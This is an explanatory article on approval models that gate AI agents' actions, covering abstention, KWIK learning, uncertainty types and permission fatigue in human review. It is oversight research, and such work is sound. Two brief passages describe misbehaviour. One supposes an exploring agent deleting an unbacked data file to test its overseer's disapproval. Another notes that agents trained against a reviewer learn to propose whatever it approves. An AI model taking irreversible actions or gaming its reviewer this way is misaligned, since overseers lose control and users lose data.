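# Knows-What-It-Knows Learning and Novelty Detection for Models That Predict Human Approval

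## What an approval model does, and when it should ask

An approval model is a machine-learning model that predicts whether a particular person, the overseer, would approve an action. The overseer can also answer questions. Engineers use approval models mainly as reward models and action reviewers. A reward model learns from human ratings or comparisons and outputs a number, which is used to train another model or choose among its outputs. An action reviewer decides, before each step an AI agent takes, whether to allow it. In both uses, a prediction replaces a human judgement, and it is safe to rely on only where it is accurate. A usable approval model therefore needs another output, "I don't know", which sends the case to the overseer. Researchers call this output abstention and write it ⊥.

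Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes an agent named Arthur that estimates how a human named Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Because Arthur estimates the ratings instead of asking Hugh for them, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined deliberation can run longer than any real one. Christiano also gives a smaller example from his own programming. He had written a function that used a crude rule to choose between two optimization methods. He could instead have labelled some examples and trained a model on them to choose either method or request more labels.

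### Why a prediction replaces the person

The most obvious reason to use an approval model is speed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked its user to approve every file write and shell command, so, as *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, the user could not start a large task and walk away. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) similarly argues that an agent needs more separate pieces of personal data than a user can reasonably stop to consider.

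The other reason is that people who face many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Those figures are weak evidence, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. A controlled test is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, partway through each, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in a study environment and not on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic sells the product that replaces the prompts. Even allowing for both, the decline within sessions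 is hard to explain except by fatigue.

This affects what the model should predict. Christiano's Arthur predicts what Hugh would say on reflection. A log of real clicks records what people approved at the time, sometimes without paying attention, and a model that fits the log perfectly will reproduce that inattention.

### The loop

When an agent proposes an action, an approval model with abstention reads a description of it and returns approve, reject or ⊥, which means that the model abstains. If the model approves, the action runs. If it rejects, the agent looks for another route. If it abstains, the system sends the overseer a query, which is a request for the correct label of one case. If nobody is available to answer, the system uses a safe default, such as leaving the action undone. The overseer's answer settles the case, and the developers may add it to the training data so that the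 model can handle similar cases later.

An approval model can miss a bad action and let it through, or raise a false alarm and block a good one. False alarms tend to come to light because the agent gets stuck or the user complains. After a miss, the action runs without review, and the training data gain nothing unless someone later notices the damage. Queries correct only the cases on which the model abstained, and the worst errors are among the cases on which it did not. As a partial remedy, Christiano's essay proposes that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur's prediction is correct, because this will also catch cases where Arthur is wrongly sure. This takes the overseer's time, but it does not depend on the model's own estimate of its competence.

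In the example used below, a reviewer checks a coding agent's actions and sees three yes/no features of each: whether the action is reversible, whether it stays inside the project, and whether the user named it. Real reviewers weigh similar things. Anthropic aims its classifier at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and it graded past sessions partly by how explicitly the user had asked for what the agent did. The three features give eight kinds of action. Suppose the training log covers only three of those kinds.

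| Reversible | Inside project | Named by user | Example | Overseer's label in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Edit a source file the user asked to change | approve |
| yes | yes | no | Edit a helper file the user did not mention | approve, 7 times in 10 |
| yes | no | yes | Change a setting in another project, on request | none |
| yes | no | no | Change a setting in another project, unasked | none |
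| no | yes | yes | Delete a data file that has no backup, on request | none |
| no | yes | no | Delete a data file that has no backup, unasked | none |
| no | no | yes | Post a report to a public site the user chose | none |
| no | no | no | Post a script to a public site, unasked | reject |

### Kinds of uncertainty

The overseer in this log is inconsistent about helper files. More examples would give a more precise estimate of the 70% approval rate but would not make the next answer predictable. This kind of randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty. The overseer may have a firm view about deleting the data file, but the log doesn't show what it is. Uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic, and it is usually defined as the part that more data would remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys the many attempts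 to formalize the distinction.

The commonest formalization uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. Write D for the training data, Y for the overseer's answer on a new case and J for the overseer's true rule, which the model does not have. Then

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D).

The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if the rule were known. The second is the epistemic part, the information that the rule and the answer give about each other. For the helper file, the total is 0.88 bits, all aleatoric. For the data file, if two rules are equally plausible and give opposite answers, the total is 1 bit, all epistemic. A reviewer that reported only a single confidence figure would treat the two cases alike because the totals are nearly the same. But only a query about the data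 file would improve the model's later predictions, because the answer would show which rule holds. The answer about the helper file would be another random draw with known odds.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can move. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, observes that measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric part. If the overseer rejects unrequested edits exactly when the helper file contains tests, then adding a fourth feature, "is a test file", would make these seemingly random decisions predictable. The terms are also less settled than the formula suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty by density, information and variance, and shows that the popular information-based score can be a poor estimate of how much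 uncertainty further data will remove.

A model is calibrated if, among the cases where it assigns confidence p, a fraction p turn out as predicted. The reviewer that outputs 0.7 for helper-file edits is calibrated on them. But calibration is an average over a particular stream of cases, and it holds only for that stream. A reviewer could be calibrated on all three logged kinds and still give 0.99 approval to deleting the data file, and the log would contain no evidence of this.

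Two further quantities describe a model that may abstain: coverage, the share of cases it answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those cases. Wu and colleagues measured both for a model that predicts whether a user would let an AI agent share a given piece of data, using 7,563 decisions by 181 people. The model was right 85.1% of the time when it had to answer every case. When it answered only above a confidence threshold of 0.91, accuracy rose to 94.4% but coverage fell to 25.9%. In a thousand requests, the threshold reduces errors from about 149 to about 15 but sends 741 requests to the user, which brings back much of the fatigue the model was meant to relieve. The real trade-off is probably worse, because the evaluation kept only decisions that participants had marked as "always" or "never" share, which left out cases where they had no fixed policy.

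### Three questions that look like one

People tend to decide whether the model should ask by answering whichever of three questions is easiest to compute. The first is whether the input is unusual compared with the training data. The second is whether the prediction is likely to be wrong, meaning that the overseer would often disagree with it. The third is whether the training data underdetermine the label, so that rules that fit the data equally well give different answers. The coding example shows how these questions differ.

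Suppose the user asks for an edit to a source file in a programming language that appears nowhere in the log. The text is very unusual, but the action is reversible, inside the project and named by the user. If the overseer cares only about these three features, every rule that fits the log approves the edit, and so does the overseer. A query would waste the overseer's time.

The edit to a helper file is the opposite case. The log contains many such edits, so the input is familiar and there is enough data to estimate the approval rate accurately. The prediction "approve" is still wrong three times in ten.

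As text, the unrequested deletion of the data file resembles thousands of ordinary file operations in the same folder, but the log contains no action that is both irreversible and inside the project. The rules "reject what is irreversible" and "reject what leaves the project" fit the log equally well, though the first rejects this deletion and the second allows it. If the model has learned the first rule and the overseer happens to share it, the prediction is right every time, and counting errors would not reveal that the log also fits the other rule. If the model has learned the second rule and the overseer follows the first, the model makes a confidently wrong extrapolation, approving the deletion every time with as much confidence as it would have had in rejecting it.

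| Case | Unusual input? | Likely to be wrong? | Underdetermined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested edit in an unfamiliar language | yes | no | no |
| Unrequested edit to a helper file | no | yes | no |
| Unrequested deletion, where the model happens to share the overseer's rule | no | no | yes |

The same confusion occurs outside toy examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a family of detectors for out-of-distribution inputs (inputs from a different distribution than the training data) measures uncertainty about the label instead. They tested image classifiers on photographs that came from the same source as the training set but showed several objects, so that more than one label was correct. The classifiers were rightly uncertain about these familiar images, and their uncertainty scores distinguished them from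 images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. (AUROC is the probability that a random novel input scores as more novel than a random familiar one, and 0.5 is chance.) Such detectors can also make the opposite error and miss a novel input. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane if the airplane happens to share the features that separate the two animals.

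*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a formal version of the third question. Its example has two regions. All the training data come from the first, where the labels are fair coin flips. In the second, every label equals the same hidden bit. A label in the second region therefore has one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic by the formula above. More data from the first region can't reduce this uncertainty, because they carry no information about the hidden bit, but a single label from the second region removes it. Young concludes that "reducible by more data" is incomplete until one says which data, and splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere removes.

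For an approval model, this is the strongest argument for queries. Doubling the log of ordinary edits doesn't reduce the model's uncertainty about whether the overseer would approve deleting the data file, but one question to the overseer settles it. Real logs will seldom exclude a kind of action completely, but Young shows that a small overlap helps little. If a share η of the data comes from the second region, the learner needs on the order of 1/η examples before the uncertainty falls much. If a kind of action occurs once in ten thousand steps, a log of a thousand steps is therefore too short to reduce the uncertainty about it much.

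### Inductive ambiguity and the tank story

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the third question inductive ambiguity identification, a term from a 2014 agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. The task is to detect automatically when the training data do not determine the classification, and to query the user only when necessary. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk by Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a classifier trained on images of house cats and dogs that is then shown a wild cat. A person knows from wider experience that a wild cat is a cat, but the training images do not establish this, so the classifier should report the image as ambiguous.

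Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a parable in which the US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. The Soviet tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the American ones under cloud, so the network has learned to measure brightness. A better classifier would detect that the training set contains no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and ask. In the coding example, reversibility and staying inside the project are confounded in the same way.

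The story is almost certainly untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, collects dozens of retellings that contradict one another and finds no primary source. The 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus that Taylor and colleagues cite calls the story a "legend". In that version, the network looks for tanks hidden among trees, and no Soviet tanks are involved. The most likely origin is a suggestion that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled making at a talk in the 1960s, that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. A real tank-recognition study from that period, by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, reports no such failure.

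A measured case from Wu and colleagues is more useful. One participant generally shared data for smart-home, travel and health tasks but generally refused for social, financial and shopping tasks. The model's accuracy for this person was 49.0%, about the same as random guessing on a yes/no question. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model wrongly applied the participant's permissiveness in the first group of tasks to the second, and the restrictiveness in the second group to the first. This is only one person, and the cause is conjecture, but the error is the kind the parable describes.

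Taylor and colleagues note that a Bayesian classifier, which keeps a probability for each candidate setting of its parameters, would become uncertain about a Soviet tank under cloud if one of those parameters represented whether light level matters. They add that finding the right variables is quite difficult in practice. They want guarantees that after some period the system makes no significant mistakes. Being right 95% of the time is not enough, since in their setting a single error may be too many. They cite knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning as the precedent, in which every answer the learner gives must be accurate and it may abstain only a limited number of times.

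## How KWIK learning decides between answering and asking

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined KWIK learning to isolate a feature shared by several efficient reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train an agent through rewards for its actions. Each algorithm kept track of which facts about its environment it had already estimated accurately. The definition closely fits an approval model, though it doesn't mention human overseers. On every case, the learner either predicts the label or asks for it, and it gets no feedback on its predictions.

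### The protocol

A KWIK problem has a set X of possible inputs, a set Y of possible outputs, and a hypothesis class H, the set of rules from X to Y that the learner can consider. The learner and its environment both have access to H, an accuracy ε, and a failure probability δ.

1. The environment picks the true rule h* from H. It may pick adversarially, so any guarantee has to hold for the worst choice.
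2. The environment picks an input x, again adversarially, and shows it to the learner.
3. The learner outputs a prediction ŷ or ⊥.
4. If the learner predicts, ŷ must be within ε of the correct value y = h*(x). A single prediction outside that range makes the whole run a failure. The learner sees no label.
5. If the learner outputs ⊥, it sees a label z. Without noise, z equals y. With noise, z is a random value whose average is y.
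6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for as long as inputs arrive.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the learner must output ⊥ at most B(ε, δ) times in a run. Ideally this bound is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and H's parameters. Li, Littman and Walsh want it to hold even if the true rule lies outside H, although the predictions can then be wrong.

The failure probability δ covers the whole run, so with δ = 0.05 there is at most a 5% chance that the learner ever gives an inaccurate answer. The data-sharing model that Wu and colleagues tested was right on 94.4% of the cases it answered. At that rate, a KWIK run would fail after about 18 answers on average.

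For yes/no labels without noise, "within ε" means correct. For an inconsistent overseer, MIRI's talk treats the true value as the probability that a person would give a positive label, and each label as a coin flip with that probability. This value is 0.7 for the helper-file edits, so a learner with ε = 0.1 that outputs 0.68 has answered correctly. A KWIK learner therefore stops asking once it can estimate the probability to within ε, even though individual labels still vary. The system's designers have to decide separately whether it should run an action with an estimated 0.68 chance of approval.

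### When the labels arrive

KWIK learning borrows from two older models of learning. In PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), the learner receives a labelled training set, then has to predict accurately on new inputs from the same distribution. In mistake-bound learning, the learner predicts on every input and receives the correct label when it is wrong.

| | PAC | Mistake-bound | KWIK |
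|---|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | one fixed distribution | any sequence, even an adversarial one | any sequence, even an adversarial one |
| When labels arrive | before the learner predicts | after a wrong prediction | after ⊥ |
| Wrong predictions | rare on that distribution | a limited number | none, except with probability δ |
| What the bound limits | size of the training set | mistakes | abstentions |

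The unrequested deletion of the data file appears nowhere in the reviewer's log, and only a KWIK reviewer has to ask about it beforehand. A PAC guarantee allows the reviewer to be wrong about the deletion, because actions that almost never occur in the training distribution add almost nothing to the error rate. A mistake-bound reviewer may approve the deletion and correct itself once someone reports the loss.

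Any KWIK algorithm becomes a mistake-bound algorithm with the same bound if it guesses whenever it would have abstained. Converting a mistake-bound algorithm into a KWIK algorithm can make the bound exponentially larger.

Real reviewers often get feedback differently from a KWIK learner. Li, Littman and Walsh mention "apple tasting", in which the learner gets feedback only when it predicts one particular label. A reviewer is in roughly this position if its users complain about blocked actions but seldom notice the effects of approved ones. It has to block something to get a label. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) includes an algorithm for the reverse of KWIK's arrangement, where the learner sees the label only when it answers.

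### Memorization and enumeration

The simplest KWIK algorithm memorizes labels: it abstains on each new input, stores the label it receives, and repeats that label whenever the input returns. If labels are noise-free, it abstains at most |X| times, once for each possible input. For the coding reviewer with three yes/no features, that is at most eight questions. With twenty such features, the limit would be 1,048,576, because the learner cannot use one memorized case to predict another.

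The enumeration algorithm generalizes from one case to another by keeping a version space, which is the set of hypotheses in the class H that agree with every label so far. If all the hypotheses in the version space predict the same output for an input, the algorithm gives that output, which must be correct because the true rule is among them. If any two disagree, it outputs ⊥, receives the label and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else. Each abstention deletes at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so the algorithm abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

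Li, Littman and Walsh use the example of a bar to show how enumeration can ask fewer questions than memorization. One regular customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner sees who is in the bar and must predict whether a fight will break out. With ten customers, there are 1,024 possible groups to memorize but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration asks at most 89 questions.

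### A reviewer that needs two questions

Suppose the coding reviewer considers three hypotheses: the overseer approves exactly the actions that are reversible, exactly those that stay inside the project, or exactly those that the user named. Suppose also that the overseer consistently follows the "named" rule, which means setting aside the 70% approval record on helper files. The rest of the log does not help the reviewer choose between the hypotheses, because under all three the overseer would approve a requested edit to a source file and reject an unasked post to a public site. No number of such records would shrink the version space.

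The agent now proposes to change a setting in another project, as the user requested. The action is reversible, outside the project and named. The "reversible" and "named" rules predict approval and the "in the project" rule predicts rejection, so the learner abstains. The overseer approves the action, so the learner deletes the "in the project" rule.

Next, the agent proposes an edit to a helper file that the user has not named. The edit is reversible and inside the project. The "reversible" rule approves it and the "named" rule rejects it, so the learner abstains again. The overseer rejects the edit, and the learner deletes the "reversible" rule. Only the true rule is left, so the learner answers every later case correctly, including kinds of action it has never seen.

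| Kind of action | At the start | After one question | After two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file, on request | approve | approve | approve |
| Edit a helper file, unasked | ⊥ | ⊥ | reject |
| Change a setting in another project, on request | ⊥ | approve | approve |
| Change a setting in another project, unasked | ⊥ | ⊥ | reject |
| Delete a data file that has no backup, on request | ⊥ | ⊥ | approve |
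| Delete a data file that has no backup, unasked | ⊥ | reject | reject |
| Post a report to a public site, on request | ⊥ | ⊥ | approve |
| Post a script to a public site, unasked | reject | reject | reject |

After one question, the learner already rejects the unrequested deletion of the data file, because both remaining rules reject it. The learner doesn't yet know which of the two rules is true.

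The number of questions the learner asks depends on the order of the inputs. If the agent had first proposed posting a report to a public site that the user chose, only the "named" rule would have predicted approval, and one answer from the overseer would have eliminated the other two. The learner can't choose its inputs, so the bound of |H| − 1 = 2 allows for the worst order.

No method can abstain less often and still never be wrong, because when two hypotheses in the version space disagree, either answer is wrong under one of them. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) builds on this point to solve, for yes/no labels, a problem that Li, Littman and Walsh had left open. It defines the extended Littlestone's dimension, which equals the number of times the best deterministic learner abstains in the worst case on a given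 class.

They illustrate this with four threshold rules. For the coding reviewer, suppose the overseer approves any edit that touches at most i files, where i is 1, 2, 3 or 4. An adversary can present edits that touch two, three and then four files. Each time, only one of the remaining rules rejects the edit, so the adversary can delete just that rule by labeling the edit as approved. The learner abstains three times, which is again |H| − 1. A learner that could guess would side with the majority of the remaining rules and make at most two mistakes, because each mistake would delete at least half of them.

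For other classes, |H| − 1 greatly overestimates the number of questions needed. There are 256 possible yes/no rules on the eight kinds of action, so the enumeration bound for the class of all of them is 255, but eight questions always suffice. Asking eight questions is no better than memorization, because a class that includes every possible rule has some rule to support either answer on any unlabelled case. The reviewer could manage with two questions only because someone had narrowed the possible rules to three in advance.

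### Linear functions

A learner can't list every hypothesis in an infinite class, but it may still be able to compute where all the remaining hypotheses agree. Li, Littman and Walsh show this with a route-finding task. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal along one of three paths and tries to take the one with the lowest total cost. Each edge has a known vector of three binary features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The weights are [1, 2, 0], but the agent doesn't know them and learns an edge's cost only by crossing it.

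Suppose the agent begins with the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It crosses four edges with features [1, 1, 1], each costing 3, and one with features [1, 0, 0], costing 1, for a total of 13. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit these observations perfectly. A standard regression that produced these weights would predict a cost of 14 for each of the other two paths, so the agent would take the middle path forever, even though the top path costs 12.

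A KWIK learner checks whether the observed costs determine each unobserved one. The bottom path contains an edge with features [0, 1, 1]. Since [0, 1, 1] = [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], the learner can infer that this edge costs 3 − 1 = 2 without knowing the individual weights. The whole path then costs 14 and is not worth trying. (The paper also gives its cost as 15, which does not match this calculation.) The top path contains edges with features [0, 0, 1], which is not a linear combination of the observed vectors, so the learner abstains. The agent tries that path, finds that these edges cost nothing, and can now solve for all three weights.

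The learner answers when the new input is a linear combination of labelled ones and abstains otherwise. Each abstention adds a labelled input that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so in d dimensions the learner abstains at most d times.

This test depends little on how familiar an input looks. The learner could answer for [0, 1, 1] without ever having seen it. It would also answer for an input a hundred times larger than any it had seen, because a linear rule determines that output too. Those answers are safe only if the true rule is linear.

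Nonlinear rules can take just as few labels to learn. If the output is the input's distance from an unknown point in the plane, three labels are enough. After two labels, the point can be in either of two places, but the learner can already answer for any input on the line through the two labelled inputs, because every point on that line is equally far from both places.

### What noise adds

With noisy labels, one answer from the overseer no longer eliminates a hypothesis. The simplest case is a single kind of action that the overseer approves with unknown probability p. The learner abstains until it has T labels and from then on outputs the share that were approvals. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, shows that

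T ≥ (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ)

labels are enough to put the estimate within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 labels. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number to 738, while cutting δ to 0.005 raises it only to 300. Precision is expensive and confidence is cheap.

For linear functions with noise, Li, Littman and Walsh cite an algorithm by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman whose bound grows as d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009) give a simpler one in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*. Their learner stores a d × d matrix Q, which starts as the identity matrix I, and a vector b, which starts at zero. When an input x of length at most 1 arrives, the learner predicts the dot product of x and Qb if the length of the vector Qx is below a threshold α. Otherwise it abstains, receives a noisy label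 z, adds zx to b and updates Q to the inverse of I + Σxᵢxᵢᵀ, summing over all the inputs labelled so far.

The length of Qx measures how poorly the labelled data determine the answer for x. If each input has only one active feature, a feature with k labels scores 1/(k + 1) and a feature with none scores 1, however many labels the other features have. With α = 0.1, the learner stops asking about a feature after ten labels. When the length is small, both sources of error are small, because the noise in past labels averages out and the starting assumption that all weights are zero has little influence.

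The number of questions is limited because the diagonal entries of Q initially add up to d, their sum always stays positive, and each abstention lowers it by at least α²/2. The learner therefore abstains fewer than 2d/α² times. To guarantee accuracy ε, the threshold α has to shrink roughly as ε², so the bound grows as d/ε⁴, again ignoring logarithms. This is linear in the number of features, where Strehl and Littman's bound was cubic, but it still allows 200,000 questions with a thousand features and α = 0.1. MIRI's talk accordingly claims only that the KWIK game is winnable for small finite classes and low-dimensional linear ones.

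### Building larger learners from smaller ones

If the designers do not know which kind of rule the overseer follows, they can run a KWIK learner for each kind. The union algorithm passes every input to all k learners. If any learner abstains, or if two give different answers, the algorithm outputs ⊥. It then shows the label to the learners that abstained and removes any learner that answered wrongly. Each time the algorithm outputs ⊥, at least one learner has abstained or at least one is removed. If learner i abstains at most Bᵢ times, the algorithm therefore outputs ⊥ at most ΣBᵢ + k − 1 times. (The paper prints the k − 1 with its sign reversed, but this formula follows from its argument.) Enumeration is the special case in which every learner has one hypothesis and never abstains.

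Suppose the true rule is either a straight line or the distance from an unknown point on the number line. Each kind takes two labels to learn. The first two inputs are 2, with label 2, and 8, with label 4. The distance learner infers that the point is 4, and the line learner infers a slope of 1/3 and an intercept of 4/3. For the input 1, they predict 3 and 5/3, respectively. Each prediction is certain under that learner's own assumption, so only comparing them reveals that the label is still in doubt. The algorithm therefore abstains for the third time, receives the label 3 and removes the line learner.

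With noisy labels, the algorithm cannot remove a learner for a single wrong answer. It records each learner's squared error on the cases where the learners disagree, and removes the worse one only after enough such cases. For two learners with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3,276 labels, in addition to those the learners themselves need.

Designers can also split the inputs into categories and give each its own learner. To keep the overall failure probability at δ, each of the k learners has to meet a failure probability of δ/k. If the coding reviewer estimated a separate approval rate for each of the eight kinds of action, again with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it would need 289 labels per kind, or 2,312 in total. Learning each kind separately avoids errors from wrong assumptions about how the kinds are related, but even a rare kind then needs all 289 labels.

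### Inputs that depend on the learner

An approval model affects which cases it receives. When it rejects an action, the agent proposes a different one, and an agent that trains against the model learns to propose what the model approves. A guarantee that assumes a fixed distribution of inputs then no longer applies. The KWIK guarantee still applies because its proofs hold for every possible sequence of inputs, including those that result from the learner's own answers. In enumeration, each abstention deletes a hypothesis, and in regression, each abstention lowers the sum of the diagonal, whichever input caused it.

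The bound limits how many questions the learner asks, but not when it asks them. The three-rule reviewer could approve ten thousand requested source edits without asking anything, and then have to ask about an action for which its rules give different answers. A long period without questions is therefore no evidence that it has finished learning.

When labels are noisy, Walsh, Szita and colleagues require the error in each label to average zero, given the errors before it. Anthropic's testers would violate this condition, because they refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so their errors became increasingly biased towards approval.

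A reinforcement-learning agent faces the same dependence, since its actions determine what it observes next. *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) describes an agent that starts by assuming every action in every state returns the maximum possible reward. It plans with this model and corrects it as it observes results. In KWIK terms, the agent replaces each ⊥ with the best possible outcome, which draws it towards whatever it has not yet learned. When it reaches something unknown, it gains a label, and the KWIK bound limits how often that can happen. Otherwise, its plan is nearly optimal. With high probability, the number of clearly suboptimal steps is therefore polynomial.

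Walsh, Szita and colleagues tested this kind of exploration on a small simulated stock-trading task, with 20 runs of 250 steps for each method. Agents using their KWIK regression learned the rewards faster than an agent using ordinary regression without exploring. An agent that combined ordinary regression with occasional random actions failed to find the correct model.

Such optimism would be dangerous with an approval model, because the agent would delete the data file to find out whether the overseer disapproved. But the KWIK definition does not specify how a system should obtain the label after ⊥, so the same learner can support an agent that experiments or one that stops and asks a person.

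### Learning from a teacher

Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010), in *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, add a teacher who watches the agent attempt a task and, if the agent did badly, demonstrates a better attempt from the same starting point. They prove that the agent then needs only a polynomial number of demonstrations for any class that is learnable in either the KWIK or the mistake-bound model. In their example, an agent on its own may have to try every setting of a combination lock with twenty on/off switches, more than a million in all, but a single demonstration shows it the right one. Because the teacher steps in only after the agent has acted, the method suits only tasks where mistakes are tolerable.

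Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, save the teacher's time by reserving demonstrations for what the agent cannot learn efficiently by itself. Before each attempt, the agent reports how well it expects to do, and the teacher gives a demonstration only if that is well below what the teacher could achieve. An overconfident agent therefore gets no help and has to learn from its own failures. In a simulated block-stacking task, the agent needed demonstrations only to learn when each action was possible, and learned by experiment how often actions failed. But an overseer of irreversible actions would want the opposite rule, because the danger there comes from overconfident agents.

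*KWIK Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Nagarajan and Ravindran, describes the method closest to an approval model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person values from their behaviour or judgements. The learner assumes that the long-run value of an action is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. In each situation, it goes through the available actions, using a KWIK classifier to compare the best so far with the next. If the classifier outputs ⊥, the learner asks the expert which of the two is better. For the final choice to be within ε of the best of m actions, the classifier has to resolve differences as small as ε/(m − 1), which is 0.025 for five actions and ε = 0.1. The expert answers only about situations that arise, and answers before the learner acts.

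Nagarajan and Ravindran had to relax the accuracy requirement because a learner that must always name the better of two actions might keep asking indefinitely when they are almost equally good. They allow any number of wrong answers when the difference in value is within a margin, and require correct answers outside it. This works well for choosing between two acceptable actions, where a small loss hardly matters, but less well for yes/no approval, where the overseer may care a great deal about the difference between an action that is barely acceptable and one that is barely unacceptable. They prove a bound on the number of questions only for one-dimensional inputs, where the bound grows as 1/ε³, ignoring logarithms, and leave designing classifiers for more dimensions to later work.

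More recent work by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, deals directly with irreversible damage. Its algorithm is for an agent that can ask a mentor for help and transfer what it learns between similar states. The reward the agent loses through imperfect decisions and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the time it spends acting, so its average loss per step and its rate of asking fall towards zero. Unlike a KWIK learner, the agent may make some mistakes.

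## What the KWIK guarantee costs and assumes

A KWIK learner avoids mistakes by asking questions, and for some simple kinds of rule it may have to ask more than any overseer could answer. The guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. If it isn't, the learner can become certain of a wrong rule and stop asking.

### Learning a checklist

Suppose the overseer approves an action only if it meets every condition on a checklist. The learner sees n yes/no features of each action but doesn't know which of them are on the list. Li and colleagues use this kind of rule, called a conjunction, to compare mistake-bound and KWIK learning. A mistake-bound learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions.

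The mistake-bound learner does well because it rejects whenever it is unsure. It is then wrong only about actions that the overseer would have approved, and an approval is very informative, because whatever features the action lacked can't be on the checklist. Every mistake therefore removes at least one possible condition. (The count is n + 1 and not n because a condition may also require that a feature be absent. That makes 2n possible conditions, of which the first mistake removes n.)

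A rejection is much less informative, since it shows only that the action failed at least one condition. If the 40 features are split into 20 pairs, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, actions with exactly one feature from each pair. For any one of these actions, the checklist might consist of exactly its 20 features, in which case the overseer would approve it and reject all the others. The checklist might also contain all 40 features, in which case the overseer would reject every one. Even after a million rejections, the learner therefore can't tell whether the overseer would approve the next action, and a learner that must never be wrong has to ask about each.

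The true worst case is larger still. An adversary can present actions in order of how many features they have, starting with none, and reject each one. This forces 2^n − 1 questions, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 features. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, gives a simpler class that can require as many questions, in which exactly one of the 2^n possible inputs has a positive label. A learner that always predicts "negative" knows the rule after one mistake, while a KWIK learner may have to ask about nearly all the inputs.

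This comparison understates the mistake-bound learner's advantage for an approval model, because all its errors on the checklist are false alarms, which users tend to notice. A reviewer that rejected when in doubt would learn the checklist after wrongly blocking at most n + 1 actions, and would never let a bad one through. The KWIK definition treats a false alarm as a failed run, just like a miss, and most of the million questions serve to prevent false alarms. But whether rejecting when in doubt works this well depends on the form of the rule. If the overseer rejects only actions that show all of a certain set of warning signs, the learner has to guess "approve" to learn quickly, and its mistakes, at most n + 1, are all misses.

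### Questions no overseer cares about

Designers who don't know the overseer's rule will want a broad hypothesis class, but many of the disagreements among its hypotheses won't matter to anyone. Suppose the coding reviewer also records ten irrelevant features, such as whether the file name contains a digit and whether it is a weekday. If the overseer's rule might be "the user named it" plus any combination of these features as extra conditions, there are 1,024 candidate rules, and the learner may ask up to 1,023 questions, which could include whether a requested edit is still acceptable on a Sunday.

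The answer is obvious to the overseer, but the definition of KWIK learning doesn't distinguish this disagreement from one about deleting data without a backup, and the learner has to resolve both before it may answer. The trivial questions also do some harm, because an overseer tired by several hundred questions about weekdays may not read the one about the deletion carefully.

With an infinite hypothesis class, a KWIK learner may never stop asking for labels. Balsubramani describes a case in which the hypotheses are all the straight lines in a plane, and the data lie on two separate arcs, one positive and one negative. The problem is realizable, since many lines separate the arcs perfectly. But because the arcs are curved, a new point on one of them always lies slightly outside the polygon formed by the labelled points. Some line that fits all the existing labels separates the new point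 from its neighbours and gives it the opposite label. A learner that predicts only when every consistent line agrees will therefore abstain on practically every new point, however many labels it already has.

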